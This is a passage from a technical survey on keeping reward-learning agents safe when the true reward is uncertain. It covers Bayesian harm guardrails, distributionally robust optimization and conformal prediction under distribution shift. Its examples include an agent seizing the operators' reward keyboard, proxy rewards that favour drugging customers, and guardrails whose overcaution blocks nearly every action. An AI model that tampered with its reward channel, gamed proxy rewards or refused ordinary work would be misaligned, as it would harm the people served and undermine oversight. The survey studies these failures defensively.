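then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at every step. The highest probability of harm that any admitted theory gives an action is then at least the true one, so a guardrail can reject actions for which this number is too high.

This result doesn't require the data to be independent samples from a fixed process, so it still applies when the agent's behaviour affects what it observes. With independent samples, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1, but only if every rival makes different predictions about the data. Rewards that differ only in a new setting don't meet that condition.

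Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a choice among ten actions whose average rewards depended on ten unknown binary values. This gave 1,024 theories, all equally probable at first. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. A 95% guarantee here requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm across all theories.

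When α was large, the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but most of those overestimates were for the safer actions. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, it usually underestimated the danger.

### The price of admitting an improbable truth

To set α correctly, designers would have to know a lower limit on the true theory's prior probability. Under a prior that halves with each bit of description, a true extension that takes 20 bits has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰. A posterior probability cutoff that admits it also admits every more probable candidate, including every shorter one that fits equally well. Since the prior weights sum to at most 1, up to 2²⁰ candidates can have a weight at least as high as the true extension's. The cutoff may therefore admit about a million rivals along with the true extension, and that maximum doubles with each further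 bit in the true extension's description.

Guaranteeing that the true theory stays in the set requires allowing more theories. The rule used by Bengio and colleagues admits at most 1/α theories. For a 20-bit true theory and a 95% guarantee, α must be less than a twentieth of 2⁻²⁰, which raises the limit to about 21 million theories.

Data usually rule out many of these rivals, so the actual number may be far smaller, but those that agree with the truth throughout training remain.

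### Whether simplicity favours the intended reward

Whether a simplicity prior helps depends on how long the intended reward's description is compared with its rivals'. In the customer-service example, suppose the click reward takes 5 bits to describe and the well-being reward takes 12. The prior then gives the click reward 2⁷ = 128 times the weight of the well-being reward. The "forbid" reward could be the click reward plus a 4-bit clause that penalises every action in the new setting, making it 9 bits long. Any length limit that admits the well-being reward then also admits the "forbid" reward.

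The comparison changes if the agent's descriptions can refer to concepts it already has. If it has a concept of well-being and can refer to it in 6 bits, a limit of 8 bits keeps the clicks and well-being rewards and excludes the "forbid" reward. Armstrong's hope that the intended reading is not much worse than the video reading depends on a similar assumption. But such an agent would also have concepts of cameras and surveys, which make unintended rewards easier to describe.

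A related problem is that some simple theories may treat harmless actions as harmful even if they fit an arbitrarily large dataset. Bengio and colleagues list this problem as unsolved, but suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could limit the resulting overcaution.

The worst-case rule can still work when the intended reward isn't the simplest one. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent whose operators type in its rewards at a keyboard. One world-model bases the reward on the number entered, and a more benign one bases it on how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is correct. If both models are in the set, a worst-case agent has little reason to do so, because seizing the keyboard scores badly under the benign model. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and say that reassuring arguments should meet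 a higher standard than worrying ones. The argument also requires the benign model to be probable enough to be included in the set.

### When the truth has no prior weight

A theory can have a high posterior probability even when the truth is not in the set. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two biased coins that mirror each other. Suppose one lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% coin by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. Two more heads than tails give odds of 81 to 1, so a 95% cut keeps only the 90% coin. Two more tails than heads leave only the 10% coin. The agent will switch infinitely often between being nearly certain of one wrong theory and being nearly certain of the other.

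*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) acknowledges this kind of limit in its guarantee, which is relative to the Bayesian posterior rather than the truth. It also warns that someone could engineer the prior or the data collection so that the posterior steers a system towards harm.

Another approach is to keep a set of admissible evaluators and apply the worst-case rule to it, without assigning a probability to every possibility. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that can do this and recommends it when the class of models may be wrong. An agent that admitted every bias from 10% to 90% would avoid the false confidence in the coin example, but someone would still have to choose that range.

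### Widening the set when sources conflict

Conflicting evidence can reveal that a model of people's behaviour is wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Learning from her words may give high confidence that she prefers toast, while learning from her choices may give equally high confidence that she prefers cake.

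Multiplying the two likelihoods, the usual Bayesian way to combine independent evidence, can then produce absurd results. Suppose each method gives its top-rated food a likelihood of 0.99, the other method's top-rated food one in a million, and pasta 0.01. If all three foods start out equally probable, pasta ends up with about 98% of the posterior. A 95% cut would keep pasta and drop the only two foods that either method supports.

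Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend retreating to a broader distribution over rewards. One way to do this is to take each feature's weight from either source, in every combination. In one of their cooking experiments, one source valued cake at 3 and the other valued toast at 3. This gives four candidates:

| Candidate | Cake | Toast | Pasta |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cake source | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Toast source | 0 | 3 | 1 |
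| Lower weights from both | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Higher weights from both | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the set contains only the two sources, the worst-case rule selects a coin toss between cake and toast, which guarantees 1.5. With all four candidates, it selects pasta, which guarantees 1. The candidate with the lower weights is not a blend of the two sources, so the narrower set's guarantee doesn't cover it.

Instead of the worst-case rule, the agents in the experiment used a version of attainable utility preservation that penalises only losses of ability. Flour could become any of the three foods, but dough could become only cake or toast. Agents whose distribution included the mixed candidates left the flour alone.

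Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a narrower method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD). It simulates behaviour that follows each source some of the time, then finds a reward that explains the mixture. Under the true reward, following any reward MIRD produces is at least as good as following the worse of the two sources. In the cooking experiment, MIRD led the agent to make dough, which is useful for cake and toast but rules out pasta. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates behaviour under the mixed candidates, so its distribution is more likely to include the true reward but less informative about what to do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues favour MIRD when the agent has to act on the distribution and MIRD-IF when robustness matters more.

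Widening the set in this way helps only where the sources disagree. Both sources gave pasta a weight of 1, so all four candidates do too. If pasta makes Alice ill, a worst-case agent with the wider set will still serve it to her.

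## What robust optimization teaches about the size of the set

An admission rule needs a cut-off, and the prior behind that cut-off is often a guess. Robust optimization offers other ways to decide how large a set should be. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the unknown is a probability distribution, and the planner chooses the decision x that solves

max over x of [ min over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ r(x, ξ) ] ].

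Here ξ stands for the uncertain quantities, r(x, ξ) is the reward of decision x given ξ, and E_P is the expected value under the distribution P. The ambiguity set 𝒫 contains the distributions that the planner guards against. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), credits Herbert Scarf with pioneering the approach in 1958, in a study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

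An example shows how much the size of the set can matter. Suppose 100 customers try a new service and score it from 0 to 10. Their scores average 6, with a standard deviation of 2. The old service always scores 5. An agent must choose which service to offer future customers from the same population, without knowing the true distribution of scores for the new one.

### Moments, reweighting and transport

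A moment set contains every distribution whose mean, variance or other moments fall within given limits. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye built such sets from confidence regions for the mean and covariance. But very different distributions can have the same moments. Half the customers might give the new service a 4 and half an 8, or 80% might give it a 5 and 20% a 10. Both have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, but half the customers prefer the old service in the first case and nobody does in the second. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a moment set can therefore give the wrong optimal value even if the planner knows the moments exactly.

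A divergence ball contains the distributions that the planner can reach by reweighting the observed data, up to some limit. One way to measure the change is the χ² divergence,

Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)² / p̂ᵢ,

where p̂ᵢ is the share of the sample with score i and pᵢ is the new probability of that score. Reweighting cannot introduce a score that nobody gave.

A Wasserstein ball limits how far probability can move. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. For example, moving 10% of the customers from a score of 6 to a score of 1 gives a distance of 0.5. The ball can include distributions with scores that nobody in the sample gave, but someone has to decide how far apart any two outcomes are.

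### Covering the whole distribution

The most direct way to set the radius is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. When it does, whichever decision the planner picks has a true expected reward at least as high as its worst case over the ball, however complicated the reward.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, give such a radius for a ball around N independent samples of m uncertain quantities. If the sample is large enough and β is the acceptable chance of missing the true distribution, the radius is

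ε = [ log(c₁/β) / (c₂N) ]^(1/max(m, 2)),

with a slightly different formula for m = 2. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on how quickly extreme outcomes become rare.

For the customer scores, a simpler calculation gives the radius. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that the sample share of customers scoring k or less is within 0.136 of the true share for every k at once. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute differences between these shares over the ten values of k from 0 to 9, so a radius of 1.36 is enough to include the true distribution with at least that probability. The most harmful change within that radius lowers the average score by 1.36 to 4.64, which is below 5, so the agent keeps the old service.

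With 100 times as much data, this radius would shrink by a factor of 10. With ten uncertain quantities instead of one, the same increase in data would shrink the radius in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's formula by a factor of only about 1.6. Halving it would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this rate is essentially the best possible for covering a whole distribution.

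Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves consider the radius too conservative for practical use. The constants are loose, so the ball misses the true distribution much less often than β allows. The formula also doesn't use the sample values, and the guarantee may hold even if the true distribution lies outside the ball.

### Covering only the value or the decision

The agent doesn't need to know the whole distribution of scores, only a reliable lower limit on the average. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, study divergence balls of radius ρ/n around n samples. For a fixed decision, they show that the lowest expected reward over the ball is approximately

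sample average − √( (ρ/n) × sample variance ).

They then choose ρ so that the range of optimal values over the ball contains the true optimal value with the desired probability. For 95%, ρ is 3.84, the 95th percentile of the χ² distribution with one degree of freedom. Coverage approaches 95% as n grows if the best decision is unique and the reward is reasonably well behaved.

With 100 customers, the radius is 0.038 and the worst-case average is 6 − √(0.0384 × 4) = 5.61, so the agent offers the new service. A ball of the same kind must have a larger radius to cover the whole distribution. The probabilities of the 11 possible scores sum to 1, so only ten can vary freely. With ten degrees of freedom, ρ is 18.3 and the radius is 0.183.

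| What the ball covers with 95% probability | Distance | Radius | Worst-case average | Choice |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Whole distribution | Wasserstein | 1.36 | 4.64 | Old service |
| Whole distribution | χ² | 0.183 | 5.14 | New service |
| Average only | Wasserstein | 0.39 | 5.61 | New service |
| Average only | χ² | 0.038 | 5.61 | New service |

Radii are comparable only when they use the same distance measure. The two balls that cover only the average both give the usual 95% confidence interval, 6 ± 0.39. The Wasserstein radius of 1.36 is valid for any sample size and any distribution of scores, while the other three rely on large-sample approximations.

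A ball can cover the average without ever containing the true distribution. Suppose customers could give any score between 0 and 10, including fractions, and the true distribution of scores were continuous. It would give each single score a probability of zero, so it could not be in the divergence ball, where every distribution puts all its probability on the scores in the sample. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore object that balls based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence usually cannot serve as confidence sets for the true distribution. The interval that Duchi and colleagues derive still has the right coverage, because it only has to contain the optimal value.

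The required radius grows with the number of quantities to cover. If the agent tracked ten measures of service and wanted limits on all ten averages at once, ρ would again be 18.3. The limits would hold for every weighted sum of the ten measures, so the agent could use them before anyone had decided how much each measure matters.

*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) uses the smallest radius that gives the ball a 95% probability of containing at least one distribution under which the truly best decision is optimal. That distribution does not have to be the true one.

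One of their examples is linear regression, where the decision is a list β of d coefficients for predicting an outcome. They use a version of the Wasserstein distance that counts the square of the distance moved. Minimising the worst-case squared error over a ball of radius δ is then equivalent to minimising

√(average squared error) + √δ ‖β‖,

where ‖β‖ measures the size of the coefficients. Choosing the radius therefore means choosing how heavily to penalise large coefficients, a standard way to prevent overfitting.

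With this method, the error in the estimated optimal value shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). Radii that cover the whole distribution shrink in proportion to n^(−1/d). Blanchet and colleagues explain that the regression has only d unknown coefficients, whereas a distribution is an infinite-dimensional object. In one version for many predictors, the penalty √δ is proportional to

Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)) / √n,

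where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution and α is the acceptable chance of failure. With α = 0.05, going from 10 predictors to 1,000 raises the penalty by only 44%. On simulated data and diabetes records, the method predicted about as well as cross-validation, and it needed only one fit.

### Testing radii on held-out data

Cross-validation tests several radii on data that the planner did not use to make the decision. The planner splits the sample into, say, five parts, chooses a decision from four of them at each radius, and scores it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used as the test.

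In the customer example, suppose each fifth of the sample averages 6. With a Wasserstein ball, any radius below 1 leads to the new service, which scores 6 on the held-out customers, and any radius above 1 leads to the old service, which scores 5. Cross-validation therefore rules out the radius of 1.36 but does not distinguish between 0 and 0.39, because both lead to the same decision.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested this approach on simulated portfolios of ten assets. With 30, 300 or 3,000 past observations, performance on new data improved as the radius grew, up to a critical point, then got worse. Portfolios with a radius chosen on held-out data tended to beat those that maximised performance on the sample alone. As the number of observations N grew, the best radius shrank roughly as N^(−1/2), much faster than the N^(−1/10) that the bound for covering the whole distribution suggests.

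A radius tuned for performance may not give a reliable guarantee. To get one, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original data with replacement. Each new sample leaves out about a third of the observations, which can serve as a test. The planner then picks the smallest radius whose guaranteed value holds in, say, 90% of these tests. In the experiments, the guarantees held noticeably more often than the target rate.

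The rate N^(−1/2) also appears in the theory, because random sampling error shrinks at that rate. Kuhn and colleagues report that a radius that shrinks faster soon has a negligible effect, while one that shrinks more slowly eventually outweighs the sampling error. If a planner instead keeps the radius r constant, then for one type of divergence ball the chance that the guarantee fails falls roughly as exp(−rN), but the guaranteed value does not converge to the true optimum.

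### Balls that are too large and data that are wrong

In the portfolio experiment, a ball with a very large radius led to equal investments in all ten assets, whatever the data showed. The result was a diversified portfolio, whereas the "forbid" reward in the customer-service table stopped the agent from acting at all.

For some losses, every positive radius is too large because it makes the worst case infinite. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which every observation is 0 and the loss is ξ². Moving a share ε/t of the probability to a distance t uses up a Wasserstein radius of ε and adds (ε/t) × t² = εt to the expected loss, which grows without limit as t increases. The squared distance that Blanchet and colleagues use prevents this. Moving a share s to a distance t then uses up st² of the radius and adds st² to the expected loss, so the worst case cannot exceed the radius.

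In other problems, the radius has no effect on the decision. The question in the title of *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) has a discouraging answer when the set is a divergence ball and the loss simply counts mistakes. The most harmful reweighting shifts probability from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. For a χ² ball of radius r, a classifier with error rate e has a worst-case error rate of

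e + √( r e(1 − e) ),

up to a maximum of 1. With r = 0.0384, error rates of 10% and 12% become 15.9% and 18.4%. A larger radius raises both but never reverses their order, so the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the original data always has the best worst case. Smoother training losses can break this exact link.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found a similar effect with Wasserstein balls. If the loss is convex, the outcomes are unbounded, and every decision's loss is equally steep, taking the worst case over the ball adds the same amount to each decision's expected loss. The best decision is then the same for every radius.

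Bad data can also make DRO go wrong. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, applied it to large real-world tasks in which the test data came from a subgroup of the training data. It performed relatively poorly and was very unstable, and they identified outliers as one direct cause. Suppose an algorithm minimises the average loss on the worst 10 of 100 examples. If five of those 10 have wrong labels and a loss of 10 each, and the other five have a loss of 2 each, the wrong labels account for five-sixths of the total, so training concentrates on fitting them.

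DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization) filters out the worst-fitting examples at each training step, according to *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), which adds a similar filter to its own method. In the example, filtering out the worst 5% would remove all five wrong labels. Zhai and colleagues report that DORO improved both performance and stability. But an example can also have a large loss because it belongs to a small group that the model fits poorly, which is the kind of group DRO is supposed to protect.

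*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises DORO's filter, noting that the algorithm has no formal convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. The filter removes the examples that the current model fits worst, so a bad enough starting point can lead it to discard good ones.

### What carries over to rewards

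A set of rewards, like a set of distributions, only has to protect the decision. The worst-case rule always chooses a policy that is optimal for some blend of the candidate rewards, so it can choose the right policy only if that policy is optimal for some blend. This condition closely parallels Blanchet and colleagues' requirement.

In the customer-service example, a set with only the click and smile rewards fails this test, because the drug beats good service by one point under every blend. Adding the well-being reward is enough to pass. Adding the crude version, which gives the drug 5 instead of −8, is also enough, because good service is then optimal whenever the crude version has more than half the weight. Even with a set that passes, the rule may not pick the right policy, because the "forbid" reward can still veto it.

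Designers could also borrow DORO's filter by ignoring each plan's lowest score and comparing the second-lowest scores. With all four candidates in the set, this removes the "forbid" reward's veto and selects good service, which has a second-lowest score of 6. But if the set contains only clicks, smiles and well-being, the filter discards the −8 that well-being gives the drug. The drug's second-lowest score is 7, so the agent hands it out. The right number of scores to discard depends on how many candidates are spurious, which designers cannot tell from the scores.

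The shape of the set can matter as much as its size. Suppose designers build a set around the average of the click and smile rewards, which gives the drug 7, good service 6, automating the surveys and paying for smiles 5 each, and doing nothing 0. If the set lets any plan's score fall by up to α, as in Gadot and colleagues' uniform case, the worst case lowers every score by α, so the drug still ranks first however large α is.

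Suppose a plan's score can fall by α for each unit of distance from what the agent did in training. The designers put good service at distance 1, the drug, the surveys and the paid smiles at distance 3, and doing nothing at distance 0 as a fixed reference. The drug's worst score is 7 − 3α and that of good service is 6 − α, so the rule picks good service when α is between ½ and 6. Above 6, it picks doing nothing. But if the designers had put the drug at distance 1, because the people who take it also click "happy" and smile, the rule would not pick good service at any value of α.

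The designers cannot use training data to choose α. In DRO, more data justify a smaller radius because the data come from the unknown distribution. The guarantees that Kuhn and colleagues review also concern new samples from that distribution. In the customer-service example, α describes plans that the agent never tried in training, so more training examples do not justify lowering it.

Cross-validation has the same limitation, because the held-out examples also come from training, where the distance is 0 and every value of α gives the same scores. The radius is therefore an assumption about how much rewards can change in the new setting. So is a budget for how many features may fail, if designers set it from training data alone. A reliable report of how one customer fared after taking the drug would narrow the set more than any number of further training examples.

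## Whether coverage survives a change of setting

Most guarantees in statistical learning assume that the environment stays the same, as Ben-David notes in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012). Conformal prediction is a useful test of how much depends on this assumption, because it makes almost no others. It uses the errors of any predictive model to build a set that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, and it needs neither a prior nor an accurate model. Researchers have worked out how much of this coverage remains under various changes of setting.

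### Nine customers and a tenth

Suppose a model predicts how much each customer will benefit from a service. Its designers check it on a calibration set of nine customers whose true benefit they know but did not use in training. The absolute errors are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. If the model predicts 6 for a tenth customer, conformal prediction gives the interval 6 ± 2, which has at least a 90% probability of containing that customer's true benefit.

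This works if the ten customers are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable, as it is for independent draws from one population. The tenth error is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has a one-in-ten chance of being the largest. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted failure rate α, the interval extends on each side of the prediction by the k-th smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With eight calibration customers, 90% coverage would require the ninth smallest of eight errors, so the interval would have to be infinite.

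*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) credits Vladimir Vovk and colleagues with pioneering conformal prediction in the 1990s. A bad model makes the prediction intervals wide but does not reduce their coverage.

The 90% is an average over cases, which is weaker than 90% coverage of the whole reward function. With an interval for each situation, the candidate set is every reward function that stays within all the intervals. It contains the true reward function only if every interval is right. If each of 100 intervals had an independent 10% chance of missing, all 100 would be right about once in 38,000 attempts.

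### From people's decisions to their objectives

Designers often don't know the true reward for even nine cases, but they can observe what people choose. *Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) builds a candidate set from such choices. In the paper's main illustration, a ride-hailing company has records of the routes drivers took and wants to recommend good ones. The cost of a route is a weighted sum with unknown weights θ, and each driver picks the best route according to a noisy perception of θ.

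The company uses some of the recorded decisions to estimate a single list of weights. For each of the N remaining decisions, it records the smallest angle between the estimate and any list of weights that would have made that decision optimal. Only direction matters, because doubling every weight doesn't change which route is cheapest. To get coverage γ, the company takes the k-th smallest of the recorded angles, where k is γ(N + 1) rounded up. The candidate set contains all weights within that angle of the estimate, and the company recommends the route whose highest cost across the set is lowest.

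If the next driver's decision comes from the same distribution, then with probability at least γ the set contains weights that make it optimal. The set can do this and still omit the true weights, for example if every driver underestimates the same road. The bound that Lin and colleagues prove on the true cost of their recommendations therefore includes the distance between the average perception and the truth, which can't be determined from the recorded decisions. The bound also requires the set to cover the next decision with certainty.

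A set can still lead to much better decisions than a single estimate. In one of their examples, a buyer can meet a need with one unit of one good or 100 units of another. Both goods cost the same per unit, but buyers perceive very different prices. As data accumulate, a standard estimate settles on prices at which the two options tie. The method then recommends either option or any mixture of them, and the average cost is about 50 times what it should be. Taking the worst case over a range of prices around the same estimate brings the excess cost close to zero.

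In tests with 1,000 simulated decision-makers, the method reduced the excess true cost by 20% to 30% when choosing routes and by 40% to 57% when choosing which items to pack. Performance improved quickly as γ rose to 50%, then levelled off or got slightly worse. With only 160 recorded decisions in total, the method did not help, because that was too few to both estimate the weights and calibrate the set.

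### When only the mix of cases changes

Suppose 80% of the calibration customers are regulars and 20% are newcomers, and the intervals cover 97.5% of regulars but only 60% of newcomers. Overall coverage is 90%. If the agent moves to a shop where the proportions are reversed, coverage falls to 67.5%, although no individual customer has become harder to predict.

Tibshirani and colleagues call this kind of change covariate shift. The distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of correct answers for each input stays the same. They restore coverage by weighting each calibration error by w(x), the frequency of input x in the new setting divided by its frequency in the old one. Here regulars get a weight of ¼ and newcomers get 4. The method also gives the new case its weight and treats its error as infinite. The interval then extends far enough to include calibration errors with 90% of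 the total weight.

The weighting makes the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With 80 regulars and 20 newcomers, this is 100²/325, so the 100 customers are worth only about 31.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wings. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases drawn from the original mix and 82.2% after an artificial shift. Using the correct weights raised coverage after the shift to 90.8%. Estimating the weights with a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones gave 91.0%, so unlabelled data from the new setting were enough to restore coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a 2024 textbook, credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with a similar repair for label shift, in which the mix of answers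 changes but the inputs that go with each answer do not.

The repair fails when new cases fall where the old data have zero probability. The calibration weights in the example sum to 100, so a new case with a weight above about 11 holds more than 10% of the total and gets an infinite interval. If nobody in the calibration set took the mood-lifting drug, the weight for someone who takes it has no finite value, and the theorem no longer applies. An agent that treats the drug's reward as completely unknown and assumes the worst case will never give out the drug. It will also reject every other untried plan, as it does when the "forbid" reward is in the set.

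Designers can hide this problem by accident. In about 2% of cases in the wing test, one type of classifier gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the new setting, which implied an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. This avoids numerical errors, but where the old data contain nothing similar to the input, it can replace an infinite interval with a finite one that has no coverage guarantee.

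### When nobody knows what changed

If designers don't know how the setting has changed, they can still bound the loss of coverage by assuming the change is small. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that coverage can fall by no more than this distance. For the two customer mixes the distance is 0.6, so coverage is at least 30%. The bound can be loose, since actual coverage here is 67.5%.

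Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration case a weight fixed in advance, usually a higher one for more recent cases. For independent cases, the loss of coverage is at most

2 × Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is the share of the total weight that case i receives and dᵢ is the total variation distance between its distribution and that of the new case. Suppose each step back in time multiplies the weight by 0.99. If the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 per step, the loss is at most 2 percentage points. If it instead changed abruptly k steps ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is about 5 points for k = 300 and 37 points for k = 100.

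An agent that has just entered a new setting has k = 0, so the bound allows a complete loss of coverage just when protection matters most. Giving the old cases no weight prevents this loss, but only by making the interval infinite.

Gradual change is easier to handle. Barber and colleagues predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, with a target of 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction had 85.2% coverage, and the weighted version had 89.0%. When they shuffled the data to make the cases exchangeable, the ordinary method had 89.9% coverage. They state that if a new case does not resemble the training data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

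*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bounds by replacing total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose errors in one setting are equally likely to be any even hundredth from 0 to 0.98, and errors in the other are equally likely to be any odd hundredth from 0.01 to 0.99. The total variation distance is 1, the highest possible, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only 0.02. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the relevant one because coverage depends only on how many errors fall below a cutoff. The paper gives a case in which the older bound permits any loss of coverage, while the new one still supports an interval with 90% coverage in large samples.

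Designers still have to know the total variation distance between the two distributions. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls this distance impractical to estimate without the two probability densities, and looks for alternatives that use unlabelled data. Unlabelled data can show that the customers have changed, but not whether a smile still means the same thing.

### When the agent's choices create the change

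An agent's choices affect which new cases it meets. Suppose it calculates a 90% interval for each of ten plans and chooses the plan with the highest lower end. If the intervals miss the true value independently, the chance that at least one misses is 65%. The agent tends to choose plans whose intervals are too high.

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies this situation for proteins. A laboratory trains a model on measured proteins, then uses it to propose new ones with higher predicted quality. The new proteins therefore depend on the training data, which Fannjiang and colleagues call feedback covariate shift. Ordinary covariate shift assumes that the new distribution does not depend on those data.

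Their method tests each possible answer y for the new protein. It replaces each training protein in turn with the new protein, labeled y, and weights the replaced protein depending on how likely the search would then have been to propose it. The method keeps y if the resulting error for the new protein isn't unusually large compared with the weighted errors of the others. Coverage is at least 1 − α for any model, as long as the search proposes only proteins that the original sampling could have produced and the quality of a given protein stays the same.

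The laboratory can calculate the weights because it designed the search. In the experiments, the search favoured proteins in proportion to exp(κ × predicted quality), where κ is the strength of the search. RLHF with a penalty for departing from the original model has the same exponential form, so its developers could in principle calculate similar weights. They would also need calibration answers whose true quality is known.

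In a test on virus shells for gene therapy, coverage stayed very close to 90% at every search strength from 1 to 7. The share of proposed proteins with infinite intervals was near zero up to a strength of 4, then rose to more than 17% at a strength of 7. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest using this rise to decide how hard to search. A reward model's score provides no comparable sign of overoptimisation.

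The method covers a single round of learning and choosing, which *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls "one-step" feedback covariate shift. The 2024 textbook describes extensions to arbitrary data distributions, but these weight the possible orderings of the data and so require knowing how probable each ordering is. Proteins are also an easier setting than people, because a search cannot change what makes a protein fluoresce, whereas an agent may change how customers judge its service.

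### Acting only where the candidates agree

An agent can do without similar inputs if it assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016) proposes that a learner keep every rule in the class that fits the training data, answer when they all give the same answer, and otherwise say "don't know". If the true rule is in the class, it is one of those that fit, so a unanimous answer is always correct. No learner with perfect precision can answer more often, because when two rules that fit give different answers, either could be the true one.

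In the customer-service example, an agent that considers only plans with unanimous scores makes the same choices as the worst-case rule:

| Candidate set | Plans with unanimous scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and smiles | Serve people well (6), hand out the drug (7), do nothing (0) | Hand out the drug |
| Add well-being | Serve people well (6), do nothing (0) | Serve people well |
| Add "forbid" as well | Do nothing (0) | Do nothing |

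The top row shows that unanimity gives no protection when the true reward is missing from the candidates. Likewise, the field robot would never output "don't know" for lava, because all its colour-based rewards agree on it.

KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning adds a limit on how often the learner may decline to answer, assuming that someone supplies the right answer each time it does. With a finite list of candidates, each supplied answer eliminates at least one, so three candidates require at most two answers. For linear rewards without noise, the learner declines only when a situation's features are not a weighted sum of those of situations it already has answers for. Each supplied answer adds one dimension to what the learner can predict, so a learner with ten features needs at most ten answers, however strange the situations are.

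*Beyond Perturbations* (2020) allows arbitrary test inputs, even ones that an adversary has chosen, but lets the learner abstain. A learner that always abstained would never make a mistake, so the proofs must also limit how often the learner rejects ordinary inputs. One step concerns a rejection rule that accepts all n training inputs. If n test inputs come from the same distribution, the chance that the rule rejects at least s of them is at most 2⁻ˢ, because a random split of all 2n inputs would have to put every rejected one in the test half. For s = 10, the chance is below one in a thousand. This argument doesn't limit the rejection of unfamiliar inputs, so an agent that meets only those may abstain every time.

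### What no learner can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines what a learner must assume to succeed in a new setting if it never abstains and has no labels from that setting. It considers three assumptions: that the unlabelled inputs in the two settings have similar distributions, that some rule in the learner's class is accurate in both settings, and that the labels for each input follow the same distribution in both. If either of the first two is dropped, the remaining two do not guarantee success.

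The cow and camel photographs show why similar inputs matter. Suppose every new photograph shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The rule people meant, whether it goes by animal or by background, is accurate in both the old and new settings. The learner sees the same data whichever rule they meant, so any answer it gives for a new photograph will be wrong under one of them.

Similar inputs don't help if no single candidate rule works in both settings. Suppose the training inputs are the odd numbers up to 1,000, all labeled positive, and the new inputs are the even numbers in the same range. Every candidate rule has the form "numbers up to k are positive", so the rules can hardly tell the two groups apart. No input appears in both groups, so no input's label changes between settings. But the even numbers may all be negative, and nothing in the data would show it.

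A guarantee is possible when both inputs and labels change only a little. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a bound by Ben-David and others on the error, in a new setting, of a rule learned in the old one. The bound is the sum of the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves in the old setting, a term for limited data, the average change in labels, and the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. With plenty of data, unchanged labels and a distance of 0.05, the new error exceeds that lowest old error by at most about 5 percentage points. When the distance is 1, as in the photographs, the bound is useless.

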